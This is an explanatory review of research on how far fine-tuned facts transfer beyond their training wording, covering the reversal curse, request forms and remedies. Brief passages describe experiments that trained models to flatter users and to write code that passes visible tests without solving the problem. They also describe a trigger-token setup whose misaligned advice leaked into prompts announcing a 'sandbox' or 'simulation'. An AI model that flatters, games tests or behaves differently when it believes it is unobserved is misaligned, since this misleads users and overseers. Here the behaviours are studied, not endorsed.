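# How far fine-tuned facts spread beyond their training wording, and whether dispositions spread further

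## What it means for a fact to be tied to its wording

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. After training it on a very large amount of general writing, developers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can give a model a fact it could not state before, or change how it behaves across many situations, for example by making it flatter its users. How far either change spreads beyond the examples varies widely. A model may repeat a new fact in the trained wording and fail when someone rephrases the question, but models also learn to state facts that no training example contains.

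An invented fact makes the possibilities concrete. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned models on facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." No such metal exists. A researcher can test the outcome in at least five ways:

| Test | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Trained sentence | "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below", for the model to finish |
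| Paraphrase | "What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C?" |
| Reversed question | "Which metal melts when cooled below −10 °C?" |
| Fact as a premise | "Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen?" |
| Missing training cue | Any of these questions, without the tag or instruction that came before every training example |

The paraphrase and the vessel question come from O'Neill and colleagues. The other rows take kinds of test that other researchers built for other facts and apply them to Zorvathine.

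A model that finishes the trained sentence has learned something from the training, but it may have stored only a string of words. The paraphrase keeps the direction of the fact, from the metal to its behavior, but changes the words around it, sometimes only slightly. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares requests about invented countries that are as close as "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", and calls each way of asking for a fact a request form. In the reversed question, the description comes first and the model has to produce the name.

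The vessel question requires a model to use the fact rather than state it. The model has to combine the melting rule with the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which it can have learned only in its earlier training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used tasks even further from the original statement. They trained a model on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Then they had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

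A training cue is a feature of the training context that a learned trait may come to depend on. Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag in front of every training document. Other experimenters train under one fixed system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A trait leaks when it appears without its cue. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model learned to give risky advice under system prompts that contained a made-up token, and the experimenters intended the behavior to appear only with that token. After this training, prompts that announced a "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode without the token also raised the rate of misaligned answers, which they had not done before.

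A fact's form is the wording, order and format in which it appears, in training or in a question. Transfer occurs when a model correctly applies something it learned in training to questions that differ from the training examples. A fact is form-specific, or tied to its wording, if the model can produce it only through forms close to the trained ones.

### Fine-tuning, the next-token loss and LoRA

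Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning takes pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired completion $y$, and adjusts the model's weights $\Phi$ to make each token of the completion more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

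$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is the negative of this sum. If the probability of a correct token rises from 0.01 to 0.9, that token's contribution to the loss falls from about 4.6 to about 0.1.

Each term in the sum measures the probability of one token after one particular stretch of text. Training on the Zorvathine sentence raises the probability of "−10" after "melts when cooled below". No term measures the probability of "Zorvathine" after "the metal that melts when cooled is", and none involves vessels. The objective neither requires nor prevents transfer. Any transfer happens because the same weights also process other texts.

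Experimenters choose which tokens count toward the loss. O'Neill and colleagues count only the answer tokens. Slocum and colleagues train on whole documents but exclude the tag from the loss, so the model is trained to continue text that follows the tag but not to produce the tag.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses

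$$W = W_0 + BA$$

up to a constant scaling factor on the second term. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and a rank of 16, which is the rank O'Neill and colleagues used, the addition has 131,072 trainable numbers, against about 16.8 million in $W_0$.

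Facts don't seem to be tied to their wording merely because a LoRA adapter is too small to hold much more than a string of words. Jang and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues each ran both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and facts failed to transfer under both. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter can hold. This is weaker evidence because the supervised training experiments measured loss, which shows how well a model fits text like its training data but doesn't test transfer.

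### Facts and dispositions

In these experiments, a fact is a particular piece of information that a model can state or use. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained four dispositions: mentioning goblins in answers on any subject, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. For such traits, the counterpart of transfer is generalization across domains. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), a trait generalizes if fine-tuning on prompts from one domain makes the model show it when responding to prompts from another.

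Zhao and colleagues trained each model under one fixed prompt $s_{\rm tr}$ and measured how narrowly the behavior stuck to it:

$$\Delta(s_{\rm tr}) = B(s_{\rm tr}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over other prompts } s$$

$B(s)$ is the strength of the behavior under prompt $s$, and the average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. If a model mentions goblins in 95% of its answers under the training prompt and in 35%, on average, under the others, $\Delta$ is 60 percentage points. A value near zero indicates wide spread only if the behavior is strong under the training prompt, because a model that learned nothing also scores zero. The same subtraction works for facts, with accuracy in place of $B$ and request forms in place of prompts, so facts and dispositions can, in principle, have a common measure.

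The line between facts and dispositions is not sharp, and philosophers have long argued over a version of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a representational view, on which believing something means having a mental representation of it that plays the right role, and a dispositional view, on which it means being disposed to act as though it were true. On the first view, the Zorvathine fact would be an item stored in the weights that some questions retrieve and others don't. On the second, the fact would be only a pattern of responses, such as agreeing with the sentence and giving sensible advice about vessels. Question-answering tests record only the responses, so a model that recites the sentence but gives bad advice about vessels might contain an item that the vessel question fails to retrieve, or it might have only a narrow disposition to recite.

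Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how consistent a model's responses are across different kinds of questions about the same case. They took 500 cases from each of three domains (medicine, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments) and asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to predict a model's decisions from its probability judgments, and the reverse, using a single number per case that they interpret as a degree of belief. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The prompts contained the relevant information, so the result does not carry over directly to facts learned by fine-tuning. It does suggest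 that strong models act in line with what they state more consistently than weak models do.

Facts and dispositions are hard to compare directly because they have different measures of success. A fact has a right answer, often one name among thousands, while a disposition such as flattery is measured by how often the model shows it, which it can do in many ways. Dispositions may therefore seem to spread further simply because there are more ways to show them.

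### Invented facts, baselines and scoring

Experimenters invent facts because they seldom know exactly what a model's original training data contained. If a model answers correctly about a real person, it might have learned the answer from a web page in that data and not through transfer. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up celebrities for this reason in *The Reversal Curse*, and they treated their companion test on real celebrities as tentative. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues built *FictionalQA* (2025), a set of documents about fictional events with matching questions, so that researchers could study the learning of facts separately from the memorization of exact text. Experimenters can also check that invented material is new to the model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), a model scored at chance on one set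 of invented logic problems before fine-tuning, which suggests that it had not learned the answers in earlier training.

Testing models on invented facts has drawbacks. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that models may generalize differently about synthetic facts than about real ones. Zorvathine also contradicts ordinary physics, which the capital of an imaginary country does not. A model may answer wrongly about the vessel because what it learned earlier about metals competes with the new fact, not because it learned the new fact narrowly.

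The chance baseline is the score a model would get without having learned the fact. Jang and colleagues rank the correct capital against 2,000 candidates, so a random guess is right one time in 2,000. Berglund and colleagues compare the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of facts that models infer from indirect evidence, uses a more careful baseline because untrained models often refuse to answer its questions, which makes their scores artificially low. In one of its tasks, models learned 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names. The experimenters calculated the baseline by asking about one function and checking how often the answer matched the definition of another. A model that always answers with one of the 19 definitions would have a baseline score of 1 in 19.

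Under the more lenient of their two grading schemes, O'Neill and colleagues report a floor of 4% for the original model without the fact and a ceiling of 91% with the fact in its prompt. The ceiling measures in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt without any change to the weights. Because the model can usually answer the questions when given the fact, a low score after fine-tuning suggests that it failed to learn or retrieve the fact, not that the questions were too hard.

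Blind guessing can't serve as the baseline for a disposition, so the baseline has to be the model before fine-tuning, under the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that an unmodified Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accepted none of a set of harmful requests without a system prompt and 76.1% of them under a prompt that told it to comply. Without this baseline, a researcher who tested a fine-tuned model under the second prompt would attribute to fine-tuning behavior that the prompt alone produces.

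The scoring method can also alter a result. Exact-answer scoring counts a response as correct only if it matches the expected string. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but Berglund and colleagues note that in their own results it suits names better than descriptions. The alternative is to have a second language model, called a judge model, grade the response. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that exact matching misses many correct answers, and that judge models favor answers in certain positions, favor their own outputs, and grade inconsistently between runs.

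O'Neill and colleagues use judge models with two standards. Strict grading requires the conclusion that the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepts a response that merely contains the fact. If a model answers the vessel question by stating only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes the lenient standard and fails the strict one. The difference between the two scores, called the accuracy gap, estimates how often a model can state a fact without using it properly. Slocum and colleagues have their judge decide whether a response fits the false claim or the true one better. They exclude ambiguous responses, so their percentages describe only the responses that the judge could match to one of the claims.

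### Out-of-context inference

Some of the most surprising transfer involves conclusions that appear nowhere in the training examples. Evans (2026), in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model writes out that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year, the reasoning is in context, because the steps appear in the text. If the model gives Cela's name at once, with no intermediate words, Evans calls the reasoning out-of-context. The model presumably combined the two facts in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token.

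In fine-tuning, out-of-context inference means reaching a conclusion from information seen only in training, with neither the evidence nor the reasoning steps in the prompt. Evans uses a somewhat wider definition, which also covers arithmetic that a model does without written steps on numbers in the prompt, and notes that other definitions exist. The primer also includes an inductive kind, in which many training examples jointly imply a fact that none of them states, called a latent fact. Part of this inference may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit the examples. Evans admits that it is often unclear whether a model reasoned or memorized, so researchers look for questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorized.

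Next-token training thus produces results that are hard to reconcile. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 410 million parameters on the capitals of invented countries. It gave the right capital 99.5% of the time after the trained wording, "The capital of X is", and never after "- Capital of X:". Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on a fact in one direction did no better than chance when tested in the other direction. Yet in *Connecting the Dots*, models trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones could identify the city as Paris.

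Differences between the experiments might explain some of this. Jang and colleagues used a very small model and a single sentence pattern for each fact, whereas *Connecting the Dots* used GPT-3.5 and about 5,000 examples, in varied wording, for each hidden place. But Berglund and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter model and 30 paraphrases of each fact, and the model still failed on the reversed questions, so neither size nor varied wording can be the whole explanation. It might also matter that Paris was familiar to the model before fine-tuning, so the model only had to connect a new label to it, while the invented capitals and celebrities were new.

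## The reversal curse and facts learned in one direction

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues coined the term "reversal curse" for a model's failure to learn "B is A" when trained on "A is B". The models they tested are several generations old, but later researchers have reused the paper's invented facts so often that results from different groups are roughly comparable.

### Invented celebrities in two orders

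Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions for fictional celebrities, and assigned the pairs at random to three groups of 30. In the first group the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The experimenters included this last group so that the models could learn that such statements also hold in reverse, and did not test the models on it.

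They then asked about the first two groups in phrasings that had not appeared in training. The largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the trained direction | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had learned the description-first facts well, so weak training can't explain the score on their reversals. The 50% score for name-first facts is partly due to exact-answer scoring, which marks a correct description wrong if its wording differs from the expected answer.

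A model with zero accuracy could still have partly learned the reversed fact if training made the correct name more probable but not the most probable. Comparing the probabilities of the correct name and a random one would detect this. Berglund and colleagues did so on the name-first facts for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. No run showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of the 12 the random name was slightly more probable on average. The typical log-probability of the correct name was about −10.5, or a probability of roughly 3 in 100,000. The test therefore found no evidence that training on the forward statement helped the models learn the reversed one.

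Several attempts to get models to answer reversed questions failed. A small GPT-3 still scored zero after training on 40,000 documents, with 100 paraphrases of each fact. Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, showed the same pattern under full fine-tuning. Order also mattered for instructions. Llama models trained on instructions that named a question and then its answer later gave that answer more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 7% when the instructions named the answer first.

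The same paper tested GPT-4 on real people, without any fine-tuning. GPT-4 was correct 79% of the time when asked for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. The experimenters then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, allowing ten attempts because the model might name a sibling of the celebrity. It named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

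Llama-1 models showed a similar gap without any training to withhold information about private individuals, which makes it less likely that such training by OpenAI explains GPT-4's gap. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4 may have seen some of these facts in both orders, although web pages about Tom Cruise that mention his mother presumably far outnumber pages about her. Berglund and colleagues also cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much particular training examples influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model predicted B from A, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with B before A, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to fine-tuning.

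### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Clean reversal tests are lacking for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. A clean test needs facts that appear in the model's training data in only one direction, but outside researchers cannot see the weights or training data of most of these models. The controlled results come from small open models.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned three ordinary left-to-right models on several sets of facts, always in one direction. The newest, a small reasoning model called Qwen-3.5 4B, correctly answered 81 to 100% of questions in the trained direction and 0 to 3% of the reversed ones. On descriptions of people, none of the three models got more than 3.5% of reversed questions right. Llama-3.1 8B got 15.9% of reversed questions right on one set of parents and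 children, but those were real people, so it may have learned some of the answers before fine-tuning. The models had to answer within 32 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning.

Evidence about frontier models is less direct. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the entity that came later in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce the later entity when given the preceding text of the article. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones without reasoning first. When it was allowed to reason, the gap shrank from about 9 percentage points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

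This gap is far smaller than the collapse in the fine-tuning experiments, but the two aren't comparable. A fact from Wikipedia may appear in both orders elsewhere on the web, so GPT-5 has probably been trained directly on many of the reversals. The check for encoding also favors direct questions, since it selects facts for which the model can already produce the later entity. These results therefore don't show whether GPT-5 would do as badly as older models on facts that appeared in only one order in its training data.

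### Why training in one direction leaves the other unchanged

Let A be a name, B a description, R the relation between them and R⁻¹ its inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by". Training on the forward statement and answering the reversed question involve two different predictions:

$$\text{training raises } p_\theta(B \mid A, R), \qquad \text{the reversed question needs } p_\theta(A \mid B, R^{-1})$$

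Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. As in the Zorvathine example, the loss has no term for the second prediction, because the model predicts the name at the start of the sentence, before the description appears. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this explanation soon after the first results.

It may seem that Bayes' rule should supply the missing prediction. For any joint distribution over names and descriptions,

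$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{\sum_{A'} p(B \mid A')\,p(A')}$$

Suppose 30 names are equally common and, after training, the model gives Barrington's description a probability of 0.5 after her name and 0.001 after each of the other 29. The formula then gives Barrington a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.029), or about 95%, given the description. So the weights contain enough information to answer the reversed question, but extracting the answer this way requires running the model forward from all 30 names and combining the results. When the model receives the reversed question, it computes its next token directly from the description, and the result need not agree with the formula.

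A language model can assign different probabilities to "A is B" and "B is A" without being incoherent, because they are different strings. Within the model's distribution, Bayes' rule relates the probability that a sentence ends with B, given that it began with A, to the probability that it began with A, given that it ended with B. But the reversed question concerns a sentence that begins with B. Inferring its answer from the original sentence would also require the model to give the two strings matching probabilities. The two orders do tend to go together in ordinary writing, as Berglund and colleagues observe, but a loss computed on only one order doesn't force their probabilities to match.

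Jeon and colleagues work the argument out for a transformer with a single layer, following an earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues (2024). Let $Y_{B,A}$ measure how strongly the token A, when it appears in the context, supports B as the next token. Let $\beta_A$ be the share of attention that the model pays to A. For the loss $L = -\log p(B)$ on the forward statement, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -\beta_A\,(1 - p(B)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,B}} = 0 \ \text{ for every token } C$$

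The first gradient is negative, so each training step makes B more likely to follow A. The second is zero because B is not in the context when the model predicts it, so the parameters that determine what follows B don't change. In a two-token example where these parameters start at zero, the forward probability approaches 1 during training while the reverse probability stays at one divided by the vocabulary size. If a document continues past B, training does change what the model predicts after B, but toward whatever comes next in the document, which may be only a full stop.

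A real network shares its weights across pairs of tokens instead of keeping a separate adjustable number for each pair, so training on the forward statement will usually change some predictions that start from B. To explain why none of that change favors A, Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update may write information about B into the model's representation of A, for example in its middle layers. Nothing would make it write information about A into the representation of B, because the update depends only on the prediction being made at that moment. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a theorem for another simplified model. In that model, many settings of the weights fit the forward facts, and some of them also get the reversals right. But the solution the theorem describes leaves the entries needed for reversal at zero, so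 the right name gets exactly the same score as every wrong one.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in a controlled study that word order was responsible for the reversal curse, rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, such as that the mother of Tom Cruise must have Tom Cruise as a child. When training presented facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

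Training a model on other facts in both directions does not seem to help it reverse a fact it has seen in only one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, paired made-up symbols and trained a model on all the pairs in one direction and half of them in the other as well. On the remaining half, reversed accuracy was 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used 20,000 synthetic facts, all but 200 of which appeared in both directions. A model trained from scratch by ordinary next-token prediction still scored near zero on the reversals of those 200. The model either did not learn the general rule that the facts were reversible or could not apply it to a fact stored in its weights.

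### When models do reverse facts

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues placed each statement in front of the reversed question, along with three worked examples, and every size of GPT-3 scored between 96 and 100%. The name is already in the text, so the model only has to find and copy it.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, made the comparison more demanding by putting the entire celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored near zero, even though the test only compared the probabilities of four names and random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared *after* descriptions in training, whatever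 the description in the question. Training had taught it which names tend to fill that position, and the correct name was never one of them. (Fine-tuning on extra statements that a model had inferred from the data in its prompt brought the score close to the in-context level.)

Models also do better when the candidate names appear in the question. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same celebrities. For facts trained with the name first, the models scored below 4% when asked an open question for the name, but picked the right name 65 to 78% of the time when given four options. This might suggest that the models had learned the reversed fact but could not produce it when asked openly.

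The description-first facts make this reading doubtful. When asked an open question about who fitted a description, the models scored 85 to 94%, as expected, since the question matched the training order. But when they had to choose the name from a list of four, they scored 22 to 31%, which is about chance. Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and most of the facts they wrote began with a name. One model, asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him, though the training data credited Uriah Hawthorne. The models apparently start from the listed names and try to recall a description for each. This works if they learned to go from names to descriptions, but not if they learned only to go from descriptions to names.

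If so, the model passes the multiple-choice test mostly by forward recall from each candidate name, which is a rough version of the Bayes calculation above. This would also explain why the four-way test on Gemini 1.5 Flash did not help, because the experimenters compared the probabilities of the four names but never showed them to the model. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two experiments used different models. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and concluded that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it. Forward recall from the listed names would explain their result equally well. Reasoning before answering might narrow the gap for a similar reason, because a model can propose a name and then check what it knows about that person.

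Fine-tuning alone produces some reversal when the fact belongs to a larger body of connected knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues invented a hierarchy of 110 categories, modeled on real animals and objects but named with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning, the model recognized reversed statements somewhat more often than chance. Their plausible explanation is that the model uses related facts. If it is trained on the fact that birds include eagles, and other documents mention that eagles have wings, it can use the wings to infer that eagles are a type of bird. The training data contains only one fact about Daphne Barrington, so the model has no such connections to use. Tests with invented celebrities may therefore understate how well models handle reversed statements about topics with many connected facts. But a model that relies on the wings is inferring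 the answer from other facts, not reversing the trained one.

### Remedies

The successful remedies all change training so that the model has to predict the name from the description. Golovneva and colleagues do this by training on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. A sentence about Barrington would become something like "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". The model still reads left to right, but the title now comes first and the model has to predict the name.

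The results depend heavily on how finely the text is divided before it is reversed. In the experiment with made-up symbols, reversing word by word gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names, because the model learned each name backwards and struggled to produce it forwards. Keeping each name intact gave 100% accuracy at every length. Descriptions were harder to recover than names. When the training text gave a celebrity's description before the name, a 7-billion-parameter model could recover the description from the name only 6% of the time if the method preserved names alone, but 70% of the time if it divided the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens, long enough to hold much of a description.

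Reversed text has limits as a general fix for the reversal curse. Golovneva and colleagues also used it in pretraining, the initial training on general text, for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model's success rate at naming a celebrity from a parent rose from 0.9% to 3.6% on the first attempt. On invented biographies, models trained this way could name a person from several details together but almost never from a birth date alone.

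Lv and colleagues trained models with bidirectional attention, which lets each token draw on later tokens as well as the earlier ones available in ordinary left-to-right training. Part of a sentence can then be blanked out for the model to fill in using the text on both sides. If the blank covers Barrington's name, the model must work it out from the description. The researchers compared this method with next-token training on GLM, a family of models that supports both. After next-token training on the celebrity data, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 0% on reversed questions, compared with 88% after blank-filling. They then adapted Llama models to a similar method and obtained about 70%. For facts trained description-first, however, the adapted method made the correct description more probable without noticeably increasing the number of right answers.

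Masking can also help a model that keeps its left-to-right attention. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a method that puts each sentence in the training example twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full, and computes the loss only on the full copy. If the first copy hides the name, the model has to produce it at the start of the second copy, after it has already seen the description. For comparison, they trained BERT-Large, an older model with bidirectional attention, to fill in masked words directly.

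These are the scores on reversed questions about celebrities trained name-first:

| Remedy | Model | Ordinary training | With the remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed random segments | Llama-2 7B | 0% | 99% | Golovneva and colleagues |
| Blank-filling | GLM-2B | 0% | 88% | Lv and colleagues |
| Blank-filling, adapted | Llama-7B | 0% | 68% | Lv and colleagues |
| Masked copy before the full sentence | Gemma-3 4B | near 0% | 45% | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
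| Masked words with bidirectional attention | BERT-Large | not applicable | 86% | Coda-Forno and colleagues |

The percentages aren't comparable across methods because the groups used different models and scoring rules. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained on half of the facts in both directions.

### Two directions, two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether masking helps because seeing sentences with gaps gives a model a more flexible grasp of the whole fact. They masked the relation and the second entity as before, but never the first entity, which they call the source (for the celebrities, the name). Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test, for both BERT and the left-to-right models. The sentences still had gaps, but the model never had to work out the name from the description. In the two-copy method, it could copy the name from the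 first version of the sentence.

Models had to learn to predict the source to reverse facts, but this was not always enough. On the largest synthetic dataset, left-to-right models reversed at least some facts if the source was sometimes masked in training. The bidirectional model succeeded reliably only if training masked both the source and the target.

The researchers then looked for signs that successful models held a single representation of each fact that they could use in both directions. They compared the model's internal activations when it answered a forward question with those when it answered the reversal. The two sets remained far apart, whereas a shared representation should have made them more alike than the activations for unrelated facts. They also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reversal from pairs of separate facts, using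 the difference within each pair. For the left-to-right models, the classifier did no better than chance when the second fact was unrelated, while for BERT it failed mainly when the two facts shared a source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

This evidence is weaker than the masking result. The activations precede different answers, a description in one case and a name in the other, so they would differ somewhat even if both answers came from a common store. The distance comparison covered only 20 facts, and a linear classifier can miss a nonlinear relationship between the two directions. The two analyses also give conflicting results on whether BERT or the left-to-right model groups facts more strongly by entity.

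Jeon and colleagues argue that masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, do reuse stored information when the order changes. This might seem to contradict the idea of separate entries. Suppose training blanks out the name in "Barrington is the director". The model learns to predict Barrington from a description on its right, while the reversed question puts the description on its left. Masking alone does not explain why learning the first should help with the second. According to their analysis, it helps because the model can store how much a word supports an answer separately from the word's position, and use position only to decide where to direct attention.

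They tested this by changing how a one-layer model encodes position. On reversed sequences of ten tokens, accuracy was 11.5% when position altered the stored content. It was 43.1% with RoPE, a common scheme that lets position affect only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, a simpler scheme of the same kind. All three versions scored above 98% in the trained order.

The two accounts are compatible. A diffusion model reuses the link from the description to the name, $Y_{A,B}$ in the notation above, which masking trained directly. The link from the name to the description, $Y_{B,A}$, is a different number, and strengthening it does not strengthen $Y_{A,B}$. A model can therefore handle a change in word order and still depend on having been trained on the prediction that the question requires.

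## Capitals that a model can state in one phrasing and not in another

Models can also fail to recall a fact when the question runs in the trained direction and only the wording differs. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) with 100,000 invented people. They trained small models from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person, which gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half.

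The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. A larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times also failed. Either of two changes to the original training removed most of the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in shuffled order. When each person had only one biography but the training text also included the questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

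To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's employer from the model's activations at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier was right about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost perfect before the text had given any of the six details. The model trained on single biographies had apparently learned to produce the employer from the preceding sentences rather than from the person's name alone, which is all that a question supplies.

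Varied biographies of some people can improve a model's accuracy on others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with a single fixed biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning may never make a fact extractable if the model first memorized it word by word. Later results with pretrained models suggest that it sometimes can. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorize invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless token. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one of 100 memorized pairs, using one ordinary phrasing, and it answered correctly 76% of the time in phrasings it had never seen. The facts may have been easier to recover because the first name and the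 token came directly before the answer, so the model could not have come to rely on other sentences in between.

### Two stages of training

A model that fails on an unfamiliar phrasing may have learned the fact too weakly, or it may have learned it well without learning to answer that kind of request. These explanations are hard to tell apart after ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a fact and its wording together. Jang and colleagues separated them by training models on request forms first and then on the facts of interest.

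In the first stage, two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. The statement-only model trained only on sentences of the form "The capital of A is B." The five-form model trained on the same facts in that form and four others: "Capital of A: B.", "Name the capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, and a short dialogue between a user and an assistant. Both copies trained on the same amount of text.

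In the second stage, both models learned the capitals of 1,000 new countries from identical training text, always as statements. Each capital appeared about eleven times, in lines scattered through Wikipedia text.

The experimenters then tested 300 of the new capitals in eight request forms, counting an answer as correct only if the model's output began with the capital. Seven of the eight forms had not appeared in either stage. Averaged over eight training runs, the results were:

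| Request form | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (trained form) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: (list form) | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

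The two models had learned the new capitals about equally well. Their scores on the trained form were almost the same, and they gave the correct answer nearly the same probability there, with no statistically detectable difference. Since the second stage was identical, the gap on the list form must come from what the models learned before they saw the new countries.

For this table, the measure $\Delta$ from the first section is the score on the trained form minus the average score on the other seven. It is 59 percentage points for the statement-only model and 28 for the five-form model. But $\Delta$ depends heavily on which forms the tester chooses. If the test had used only sentences like "I know that the capital of X is", the statement-only model would have seemed to transfer its facts almost perfectly.

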